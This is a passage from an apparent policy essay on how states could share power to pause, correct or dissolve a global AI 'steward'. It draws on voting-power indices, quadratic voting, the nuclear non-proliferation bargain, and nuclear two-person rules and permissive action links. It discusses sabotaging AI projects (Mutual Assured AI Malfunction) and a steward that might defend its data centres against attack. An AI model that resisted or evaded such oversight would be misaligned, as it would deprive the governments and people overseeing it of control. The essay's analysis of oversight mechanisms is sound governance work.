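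The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised in 1954, is based on the orders in which members could join the yes side one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota, the number needed to win. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Three states can join in six orders, and if the largest is pivotal in four and each of the others in one, their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

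The two indices can differ a great deal. In the UN Security Council, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If we count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which simplifies the real rule, an elected member is pivotal only when it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected members. This happens in about one in 536 orders. By the Shapley-Shubik index, the ten elected members therefore have 1.9 percent of the power and the permanent members have 98.1 percent. By the Banzhaf index, the permanent members have only 83.5 percent.

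The gap arises because the Banzhaf index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so most votes are fairly evenly split. The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to votes in which nearly everyone agrees, which is when a veto matters most. Governments often agree, so its higher figure is probably a better guide to how much power a veto over a steward would give.

### The square-root law

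At the conference that founded the UN in 1945, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the veto by arguing that giving countries equal votes would give each Icelander as much voting power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010). Votes could instead be allocated in proportion to population, but the British scientist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that this would give large countries too much power.

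Penrose treats a council vote as a two-stage election. A majority in each country decides how its delegate votes, and then the delegates vote. If *N* people in a country vote independently, each as likely to say yes as no, the chance that one person's vote decides the national result is about √(2/(π*N*)). This chance is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the population. If every resident voted, an Indian would have about one chance in 48,000 of deciding India's position, and a Tuvaluan about one in 121.

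Under the square-root law, a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population, so that voters in every country have the same influence on the council's decision. A Tuvaluan is about 397 times as likely as an Indian to cast the deciding vote in their own country, so India's delegate needs about 397 times the voting power of Tuvalu's.

Worldometer's *population by country*, which uses UN estimates for 2026, shows how much depends on the rule:

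| | Equal votes | Votes by population | Square-root votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's votes for each one of Tuvalu's | 1 | 157,700 | 397 |
| India's share of all votes | 0.5% | 18% | 4.6% |
| Tuvalu's share of all votes | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Voting power depends on the quota as well as the weights. If a decision needed every vote, Tuvalu would have as much power as India whatever their weights. In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed square-root votes for the European Union's Council of Ministers, with a quota chosen to keep each country's power in line with its weight (*Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) describes the scheme). *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) gives the best quota as 62 percent when the EU had 25 members and 61.5 percent when it had 27.

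The press called the scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise because it gave the largest countries more power than one EU treaty did and less than another. About fifty scientists signed an open letter supporting it. The governments chose a double majority of states and people instead.

The quota that best equalizes individual influence falls as a body grows. A normal-curve approximation puts it at about 55.5 percent for the UN's 193 members. A steward's founders would probably want to require more votes than that for a correction. But a two-thirds quota would give India less power than its square-root weight implies, and small countries more. The founders would have to choose between making correction difficult and keeping individual influence equal.

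A more basic objection is that people don't vote independently. If they did, the vote in a country as large as India would come within 0.003 percentage points of an even split nineteen times out of twenty. Real voters follow parties, religions and the same news, so large electorates are rarely that close to a tie. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi, 2004) tested the law against American and European elections and found that a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to the population, not to its square root. On that evidence, allocating votes in proportion to population is about right.

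Governments don't vote independently either. If 193 governments did, and each was equally likely to vote yes or no, a motion would win two-thirds of the votes about twice in a million attempts. Lockwood Payton reports that the UN General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote.

These objections seem to defeat the claim that square-root votes give everyone in the world equal influence. The rule is easier to defend as a bargain. Tuvalu would give up equality with India, and India would settle for far fewer votes than its population could justify. But nothing in the mathematics makes the square root a better bargain than, say, the cube root.

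### A 52 percent share

The international AI project MacAskill proposed for Forethought would assign votes by investment and give the United States 52 percent of the equity. Under a simple majority, the United States would be the only critical member of every winning group. It would therefore have 100 percent of the voting power on both indices, even though the other members could hold nearly half the votes.

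Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Companies get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 percent of equity on offer, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. Other states could prevent this by buying only slightly more than one of those 23 percentage points, which would bring the American share below two-thirds.

That calculation assumes that countries can vote with the 10 percent of equity reserved for those that agree not to train the most advanced models. The draft treaty is unclear on this, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some of these countries might not be members. If the reserved equity carried no votes, the American share could reach 52/67, or 77.6 percent. Other states would then have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring it below two-thirds.

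The draft treaty omits the founders' separate vote, and that omission would matter even if every share carried a vote. If one friendly state bought 15 percent of the shares, it and the United States would together hold 67 percent, enough to change the AI's goals over the objections of all eight other founders. Under MacAskill's summary, which keeps the separate vote, the two states would also need the support of at least five of those founders. A steward's charter should include the founders' separate vote because shares can change hands.

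Intelsat, which MacAskill uses as a model, had a weaker safeguard. Forethought's survey of voting rules reports that, under the interim agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 percent, which required no European support. European members acting together could therefore delay an important decision for two months but not prevent it. A similar rule for a steward would give opponents time to argue against a change to its goals.

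### Votes to stop and votes to continue

A blocking share works like a veto, and its effect depends on what happens to the steward when a vote fails. Suppose 193 states have one vote each and a decision takes two-thirds, or 129 votes. Any 65 states can then keep the steward in office if the vote is to dissolve it, or remove it if the vote is to renew its mandate. Both indices give every state the same power in either case, because they measure how often a state's vote changes the result, not what follows when the vote fails. The founders therefore have to choose that default separately, after they have settled the weights and the quota.

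The default also determines how silence is counted. At the World Trade Organization, a decision passes by consensus if no member present formally objects, so members who stay away or say nothing cannot block it. If a steward's mandate were renewed this way, it could continue for decades because nobody paid attention. If dissolution worked this way, a poorly attended meeting could end the mandate while most states said nothing. A decision that serious should require recorded votes in favour, with absence counted as a refusal.

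Someone must also decide when negotiation has failed and voting should begin. Delegates at the UN's conference on the law of the sea had agreed to seek consensus first, so before voting on any matter of substance, they had to decide by a two-thirds majority that consensus was out of reach. Under such a rule, slightly more than a third of a steward's overseers could delay a correction by insisting that talks continue. The charter could prevent this by setting a date for the vote.

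### Two majorities at once

A charter could count votes both by state and by population and require a majority of each, as the European Union does. In *Reconciling Power and Equality*, O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe how a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia combined rival claims to power in one vote, and they recommend the method to international organizations as the natural counterpart of a two-house system. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries requires the approval of three-fifths of its members, holding four-fifths of the voting power, to amend its rules.

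Suppose correcting the steward requires the support of three-quarters of the 193 UN members, representing three-quarters of the world's people. At least 145 states would then have to agree. INED's *All countries*, which follows UN projections, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion in 2026, so those states would also need a combined population of about 6.2 billion.

Any 49 states could block the correction. The 49 least populous, up to and including Slovenia, have 30.9 million people in total, or 0.37 percent of humanity.

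To block on population, a group of countries needs more than a quarter of the world's people, and no single country has that many. India and China could block together, with 34.8 percent. India could also block with the United States and Indonesia, with 25.5 percent. China and the same two partners would have 24.7 percent, so they would need one more country with about as many people as North Korea.

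The drawback of a double majority is that either side can block a decision. Lowering both thresholds would make blocking less likely, but adding square-root votes would not help. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) found that when square-root votes are combined with a large minimum number of states, influence stays close to equal only if the quota is so high that hardly anything passes.

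The effect of the double majority depends heavily on the default. If it is required to correct the steward, governments representing 0.37 percent of humanity can block the correction, which leaves the steward's goals as they are. That makes it a reasonable way to authorize a change. Requiring it to keep the steward in office is very dangerous, because the same governments could then dissolve the steward by blocking renewal.

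Counting people through their governments also exaggerates how united they are. India's delegate would cast the votes of nearly 1.5 billion people as a bloc, even if half of them disagreed. A global citizens' assembly chosen by lottery could supply the second majority instead, since a lottery represents countries roughly in proportion to their populations. In an assembly of 1,000, people from India and China would together have about 348 seats, but they could vote against one another and against their governments. This would work only if those governments could not control the draw or the members' votes.

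### Paying for votes

None of these rules gives more influence to a state that cares more about a decision. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl criticize majority rule for this and argue that supermajorities and weighted votes are poor remedies. They propose quadratic voting, in which voters buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they want, so one vote costs one unit and ten cost a hundred.

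The price rises this steeply so that people reveal how much they care. The tenth vote adds 19 units to the bill and the twentieth adds 39. A voter buys until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to her, so someone with twice as much at stake buys about twice as many votes. If all voters think an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result, the side with more at stake in total should win. If every vote cost one unit, the few people with the strongest feelings would keep buying and decide the result.

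Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, recommend the idea for bodies of states. They start from a trade-off: a higher voting threshold makes agreement harder to reach, while a lower one makes it easier for a majority to exploit the states it outvotes. They think international voting rules work badly mainly because nobody has found a good way out of this trade-off, and less because of great powers or weak international law.

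In theory, quadratic voting lets a minority with a great deal to lose buy enough votes to win, without giving it a permanent veto that it might use over trivial matters. Nobody would have to measure people's stakes for them. If the steward's coastal plan would flood an island, the islanders could show how much their home was worth to them by buying votes.

But governments could only spend what they have. If the first vote costs $1 million, an island government with $64 million to spare can buy eight votes, while a rich government can spend $6.4 billion to secure a minor convenience and buy eighty. The rising price reduces the advantage of wealth, since a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes, but a large advantage remains.

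The founders could give each voter a budget of credits that voters cannot exchange for money. They would then have to decide whether each state or each person gets the same number, which is the original allocation problem again. Credits also work best when voters have many decisions to spread them over. Dissolution would happen at most once, so a cautious state might hoard its credits for that vote and take little part in the others.

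Quadratic voting is also unusually easy for a group to exploit. One state spends 100 units to cast ten votes, but ten allied states that cast one vote each spend only ten units in total. Someone who had captured several holders would have the same advantage.

The strongest reason to keep cash out of these decisions is that a faction that gained control of the steward's goals could direct the world's wealth to itself and repay whatever it had borrowed to buy votes. It could outbid everyone who only wanted the steward to keep treating them fairly, because it would gain more from winning than any of them could afford to pay.

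Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new or unusual for international organizations to adopt soon. The founders could try it with voting credits on smaller, more frequent questions, such as how the steward should divide river water or fishing rights. A landlocked country could then save its credits for votes on its rivers instead of using them on fishing.

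## What is owed to nations without a key

If nine founding states kept all the keys to the steward, the other 184 members of the United Nations would have no say over it, whatever voting rules the nine adopted. About nine-tenths of humanity would then depend on a system that their governments could neither stop nor keep running.

Governments without a key would have two complaints. They could not pause or correct the steward, and they could not stop the keyholders from doing so. Suppose the steward allocates the world's fertilizer and sends part of Malawi's share to countries where it will grow more food. Malawi's harvest shrinks, and a right to start a pause or correction would help its government. A year later the steward is working well, but the keyholders pause it for ten days because of a fault in European banking. Malawi's hospitals run out of medicines that the steward had been ordering,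 and its government would now need a right to block the pause. Granting one of these rights may not resolve the other complaint.

### What excluded governments ask for

Developing countries already object to how little say they have in decisions about present-day AI. In September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier.

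Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

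A year earlier, the foreign ministers of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, India and South Africa, had called for globally representative governance of AI under the UN (ITWeb, *BRICS foreign affairs ministers call for inclusive AI governance*, 2025). BRICS is an awkward representative of excluded countries, because its members China and Russia already have vetoes in the Security Council.

Governments without a key mostly want access to AI and a part in writing its rules. That may be enough while a country can switch from one company's model to another's. Under a single steward, a country that had helped write the rules could still lose its hospital supplies if someone else ordered a pause.

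### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which also divides countries into two classes. Under the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a country is a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joins promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

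In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set more precise obligations for countries without nuclear weapons than for countries with them. Countries without weapons had to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days and bring them into force within 18 months of starting negotiations. The nuclear states' commitment to disarm, in Article VI, has no deadline beyond "at an early date" and doesn't specify how many weapons anyone must give up.

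In January 2025 nine countries still had 12,241 nuclear warheads, nearly 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026 that "commitments remain unfulfilled". The total is far below its Cold War peak of around 70,000, but Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts through their own decisions and agreements, which other countries could not enforce. The last agreement limiting the two arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor.

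The NPT's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for frustrating disarmament, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference's president gave a narrower, more immediate cause, naming a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme as "a very important reason", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Because the conference decides by consensus, a quarrel between Iran and the United States was enough to leave 130 countries without a joint statement on disarmament.

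Many countries without nuclear weapons had already tried another route, adopting a treaty in 2017 that forbids its members to develop, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. In the preamble, the members object to "the slow pace of nuclear disarmament", and the treaty requires any nuclear-armed country that joins to destroy its weapons by a fixed deadline (Centre for International Law, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). By November 2026 it had 75 members and 26 more signatories, but neither the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea nor any NATO country had joined, according to ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear* (2026). The treaty may make nuclear weapons less respectable, but it cannot bind nuclear-armed countries that have not joined.

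### What carries over to a steward

A steward's founders could offer a similar bargain. Other countries would agree not to build a rival system in return for the steward's services and a promise of keys later. The NPT's history is a good reason to put dates in that promise. Founders who had only agreed to negotiate in good faith could do so for sixty years without giving anyone a key. If the charter transferred a particular key on a particular date, the founders would have to act to keep that key.

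Countries without keys should also be careful about making an unequal arrangement permanent. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which a simple majority of its members could decide how long to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without weapons gave up an unusual chance to use their numbers, because any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. A steward's charter could set an expiry date for the founders' exclusive hold on the keys without setting one for the steward itself.

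The bargain's promise of shared benefits would be easier to keep with a steward. Disarmament depended on governments choosing to carry it out year after year, but a steward that obeys valid orders would deliver medicines or pay dividends for as long as its charter required. The keyholders might amend the charter, so any change to the clauses that provide these benefits should require the consent of the countries that receive them.

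The comparison fails in two other ways. Countries that joined the NPT gave up a weapon and went on governing themselves, but Malawi would be accepting the steward's decisions about its own harvest. Malawi would also lose no service it relied on if the United States scrapped its warheads, whereas it might lose many if the founders dissolved the steward. It therefore has much more reason to want a share in that decision than to want the founders to give up their power altogether.

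### Shared keys, reviews and reasons

The 54 African members of the UN could share one regional key. If a simple majority could decide to use it, 28 governments could outvote the other 26, which might include Malawi. A regional key would work best against harms that neighbours share, such as a drought or an epidemic.

Keys could also rotate, as the UN Security Council's ten elected seats do. Those seats are shared among 188 countries in two-year terms, so if turns were even, each country would serve about once every 38 years. A key held twenty years ago doesn't help a country that the steward is harming now. Rotation gives holders a reason to treat countries without keys decently, since they will soon be in the same position, but it also gives a government about to lose its key a reason to sell its vote.

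Countries could use a right to trigger a review whether or not it was their turn to hold a key. Under the NPT, a third of the members can force a conference on a proposed amendment, and under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a third can call an extraordinary meeting. If all 193 UN members belonged to the steward's charter, that would take 65 countries. Malawi would struggle to find 64 others that cared about a problem with its fertilizer supply. A country that could show serious harm should be able to trigger a review alone, with an independent panel to reject frivolous requests.

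Even then, the holders could hear the case and change nothing. The right would be stronger if the steward had to suspend the disputed measure in that country until the review ended. Malawi's fertilizer would keep arriving in the meantime, although other countries would get less.

Notice and reasons would be easier for the founders to accept. A country that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and explain what extraordinary events led to its decision. A charter could require the same of holders who want to correct or dissolve the steward. In three months Malawi could stock up on medicines and train people to order more. Holders could explain an urgent pause only afterwards, and reasons alone would not restock the hospitals. But a deadline of a day or two for giving reasons would still improve on the US government's letter of June 2026,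 which gave no details of its concern.

### Keeping services running during a pause

If Malawi cannot prevent a pause, the founders could at least guarantee that its essential services continue. The longest pause the charter allows would then determine how much each country needs in reserve. With a 14-day limit, hospitals would need 14 days of medicines, plus enough to last until deliveries restart, and someone would have to be able to run the power grid with simpler software or by hand. Holders who wanted a longer pause would first have to show that supplies would last.

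Malawi probably couldn't afford these arrangements, and the key holders should pay for them because they decide when to stop the steward. They should also switch off the steward's local services for one day each year to find out, before a real emergency, whether anyone still remembers how to run the grid.

This remedy also helps the holders, who would be less afraid to pause a steward they doubted if they knew that people in other countries would survive the pause. It does much less for Malawi's other complaint, because a reserve of medicines won't make the steward send more fertilizer.

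### A share of the profits

Suppose the project in MacAskill's plan for Forethought made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and all 193 UN members qualified for the 10 percent of equity reserved for countries "in good standing". Each country would get about $259 million a year from the half of that equity shared equally, and about $6 per inhabitant from the half shared by population.

Tuvalu would receive about $27,600 per person and India about $6.20. The half split equally among countries could transform the smallest ones but would hardly matter in large ones. The United States' 52 percent share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, though it would also have invested in proportion. If the founders mainly want to reduce poverty, they should distribute more than 10 percent and allocate most of it by population.

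Countries in good standing would get other benefits, including access to some of the project's models and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people within its borders. That promise may be worth more to a country without a key than the money. A steward's charter could require the steward itself to keep it.

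To stay in good standing, a country must not attack a member or train AI above a set computing threshold without permission. The members decide by a two-thirds vote whether it has complied, and a country that fails loses its benefits and all AI-related trade. A government that depended on that trade would be reluctant to criticise the members. An independent court would be a safer judge of who has broken the rules.

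The NPT also shows the risk of promising specific benefits. Its Article V offered countries without nuclear weapons cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which some engineers once hoped to use to dig canals. Hardly any government would want one now. A share of the steward's earnings is less likely to become useless, but it ends if the key holders dissolve the steward, and it gives a country like Malawi no way to object to anything the steward does.

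### A right to leave

Malawi could also have the right to withdraw its territory from the steward's rule with three months' notice, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This right might have some effect even if Malawi never used it, because the keyholders would know that a country they neglected could leave.

Leaving would not protect Malawi from decisions about the rest of the world's fertilizer, and there would be no other steward to join. The right to leave would also be worth little if the founders cut off trade with countries that left. Under MacAskill's terms, a country outside the project keeps its benefits as long as it stays in good standing, and a steward's charter should treat former members the same way.

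Letting governments decide this alone is also risky, because a ruler might withdraw his country so that the steward could no longer protect people he intended to persecute. Requiring a referendum would help if outsiders could make sure the vote was free.

### Countries that could sabotage the steward

Some countries without a key could threaten to attack the steward's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats already restrain the race to build superintelligence. A state that tries to get far ahead may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals cannot accept either outcome, so they will disable the project before it succeeds.

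"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotaging a rival's AI project would be fairly easy, because hackers and missiles can reach large data centres, and building them underground would take years longer and cost far more. A government that expects sabotage therefore has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

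If they are right, China would have an unofficial veto over any steward that the nine founders tried to build without its consent. China could also use the threat to bargain. Hendrycks and colleagues note that states could use it to demand inspections, and they suggest "joint off-switches" to make the standoff more stable. A joint off-switch would be very close to a formal key.

Malawi could not make a credible threat of this kind. The strategy also aims to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", including terrorists and small pariah states, so some weak countries would find it even harder to acquire the means.

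Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has not done much to protect weaker countries either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their idea to Stuxnet, software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. At the 2026 review conference, Iran and some other countries complained that the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian facilities under IAEA safeguards, while many other states were concerned about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Whoever was right, two nuclear-armed countries were using force against a country without nuclear weapons.

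The proposal has a problem even between great powers. Deterrence requires each side to know what the other will tolerate and when the other has acted. Hendrycks and colleagues want those limits to be clear, but they also recommend covert cyberattacks that leave few signs. A government whose training run failed might not know whether a rival had sabotaged it as a warning or the software had a bug.

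Sabotage would be a poor substitute for override authority once a steward was in office. It could stop the steward but not correct it, and stopping it would cut off supplies to everyone, including hospitals in Malawi. The steward might also defend its data centres well enough that China could no longer threaten them. That prospect would give China a strong reason to insist on a formal key before the steward took office.

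The founders might be wise to agree, but rewarding the capacity for sabotage would encourage other countries to acquire it. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date was meant to prevent something similar, yet India, Pakistan and North Korea later tested nuclear weapons. The founders could reduce the incentive by also awarding keys on grounds that Malawi could meet, such as how much its people would lose if the steward failed or stopped.

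## Nuclear two-person rules and weapon locks as precedents

Governments with nuclear weapons have spent about eighty years working out which of their own people may use them and how to stop everyone else. Most of their methods control the people who carry out an order but not the person who gives it. This may limit their value as precedents for a steward, although some, such as paired keys and coded locks, look as if a designer could copy them directly.

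### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem these methods try to solve the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. These demands conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a missile will also stop a loyal one if a surprise attack has killed everybody who knew the code. Scott Sagan wrote that American commanders had been "asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

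A steward's designers face the same conflict, because a valid order to pause must always take effect and nobody without authority should be able to give one. But Feaver's dilemma covers only part of the choice between wrongful use and failure to act, because it leaves out whether a valid order is a good one. If a president orders a senseless strike and the missiles launch, the system has met both of Feaver's demands. Designers can therefore learn a lot from nuclear practice about transmitting holders' decisions, but much less about getting good ones.

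### Two people and a lock

The American two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Both people must be trained and know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers turn their keys together to cast one "launch vote". According to an Air Force description in Wellerstein's *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017), a launch needs two votes, so it normally takes four officers in two places.

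Suppose one officer in a thousand would turn a key without orders. If each officer's choice were independent of the others', the chance would be one in a million that both members of a given pair would do so, and one in a trillion that all four members of two given pairs would.

The rule helps much less if the whole crew is willing to misuse the weapon or if somebody overpowers them. American inspectors saw this danger when they toured NATO bases in 1960. On one runway they found a foreign pilot sitting in an allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

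After the tour, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, recommended electronic devices to improve control. President Kennedy halted further shipments to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which he signed on 6 June 1962, committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces had them. The locks, now called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

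Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memorandum listing four things such a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. It could stop one disturbed person from using a weapon. Existing safeguards already did part of this.
2. It could satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, a question Wiesner left outside his review.
3. It could stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle. Wiesner thought the available locks would certainly deter this.
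4. It could make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it. The available locks could not fully do this, because engineers had yet to develop a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock.

A weapon lock works even if everyone at the base wants to fire, because they still need a code that someone elsewhere holds. Suppose two engineers on night duty send orders to the steward on behalf of the people with authority to correct it. If someone bribes both engineers, a two-person rule will not stop them from sending a false correction, but requiring a code that only those with authority know will.

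The locks also moved power to Washington. American officers resisted them at first but later accepted them, partly because they could spread locked weapons over more bases without losing control of them. Allied governments got weapons on their soil that they could not use on their own. If the United States offered, as a safety measure, to fit locks to the founders' kill switches in MacAskill's plan and keep the codes, the other founders should refuse.

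### Locks that slow people down

A lock is useful only if the people who work with it keep it locked. Wiesner's memorandum already allowed commanders at any level to hold the code and, if circumstances required it, to give it to the American custodian next to the weapon. Wiesner acknowledged that giving the custodian the code would return the weapon to the state of readiness and control it had before it had a lock.

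Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the secret unlock code in the silos to eight zeros, and that the launch checklist required crews to make sure the dials showed only zeros. By his account, the generals worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a code that might delay an authorized one. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

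The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) objected instead, in *The secret code is 00000000*, that Blair had confused permissive action links with "use control systems", a separate kind of safeguard. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, not missiles in American silos, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on the silos until a feasibility study was ready. So even if Blair was right about the zeros, the generals were not necessarily defying Kennedy's order.

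Blair had worked in the silos, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny an embarrassing story, but these facts don't settle who was right. Less dramatic evidence lends Blair's claim some support. In 1981, almost twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed for some bombs as a stopgap.

Engineers who fear pausing a steward too late would have a similar motive to tape the code to the console. Outside inspectors should therefore check that the lock accepts the right code and rejects a wrong one, and that the engineers on duty don't already know the right one.

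### One person at the top

Two-person rules and weapon locks do not restrain the American president. The Congressional Research Service states that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Wellerstein concludes that the order goes straight from the president to the military. Former defense secretary William Perry told him and his colleagues that a defense secretary's objection would have no legal or practical effect.

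The one-in-a-trillion figure applies to four officers who have no orders and act independently. When an order arrives with the right codes, all four are trained to turn their keys, so their decisions are much less independent. Two officers in the same chain of command protect well against each other's private impulses, but they don't independently judge what their commander wants.

The US president's sole authority to order nuclear attacks began as a way to prevent them. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), President Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, the Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to use another bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

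People today usually defend the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons by citing the need for speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Kennedy said there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "history had given him this power".

Neither reason supports giving one person the power to correct a steward. A committee of civilians could have restrained the lieutenant colonel just as well as Truman did, and the argument from speed applies only to pausing the steward.

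A sole keyholder is also a single point of failure. Knight-Boyle repeats a report that President Clinton lost his nuclear codes for months. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI recovered the card from the rubbish. If a steward's only keyholder were incapacitated or had lost the key, nobody could order even a justified pause.

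### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that Hering had assumed some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course and told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He appealed for two years, then had to leave the service and became a truck driver (*An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age*, Slate, 2011). Hering could use the codes to verify who had sent an order, but not to judge the sender's state of mind. Wellerstein points out that the military continually evaluates the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons, but he knows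 of no such check on the president.

James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defense secretary, may have provided an informal check at the time. He reportedly sent word that anyone who received an unusual order from the president should ask Schlesinger first. But the instruction would have helped only if officers delayed an order they had a duty to carry out. Wellerstein does not count this kind of arrangement as a check, since it amounts to hoping that the system will break in a convenient way. The Congressional Research Service thinks that officers who doubted an order's legality would be more likely to talk the president into changing it than to refuse.

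A steward that obeys valid orders could verify the holders' signatures, but it would carry out the order even if somebody had threatened or deceived them. The charter could let people ask Hering's question by entitling anyone who handles a correction order to demand written reasons and a day's delay. The holders should not be able to dismiss them for asking. Because the steward would already be paused, a day's delay would usually do little harm compared with a bad correction.

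### A second official's consent

Several American proposals would require someone besides the president to approve a first strike. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, a bill Representative Scott Peters introduced that May, would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders, in the week before the strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The bill makes exceptions for a war Congress has declared, a response to a nuclear attack, and a missile launch that warning systems have detected.

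The president can dismiss the defense secretary and appoint one who will sign. A legal strike can also be a terrible idea. The exception for detected launches is understandable, since nobody could get a certificate to Congress in ten minutes. But the president would still decide alone when there is the least time to discover a mistake, and the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War.

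Another bill would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Sirota quotes and supports it in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*. The bill is a much better check, because a president can't dismiss members of Congress, but it would be slow, and a public vote would warn the enemy. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), recommends a lighter requirement that the president consult congressional leaders first. They might talk a president out of a rash strike, but they could not forbid it.

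Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains that presidential control rests on ordinary statutes as well as the Constitution, so Congress may have some room to act. Both bills would forbid the government to spend money on an unapproved strike. If a president ordered one anyway, officers would still have to refuse, which Sirota hopes his preferred bill would encourage.

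A steward's charter can improve on this by making a correction order invalid without a second holder's consent. The steward won't carry out an invalid order, so nobody has to risk a career by refusing one. The first holder still must not be able to appoint, dismiss or promote the second, and the two should have separate advisers.

### Two governments with a key each

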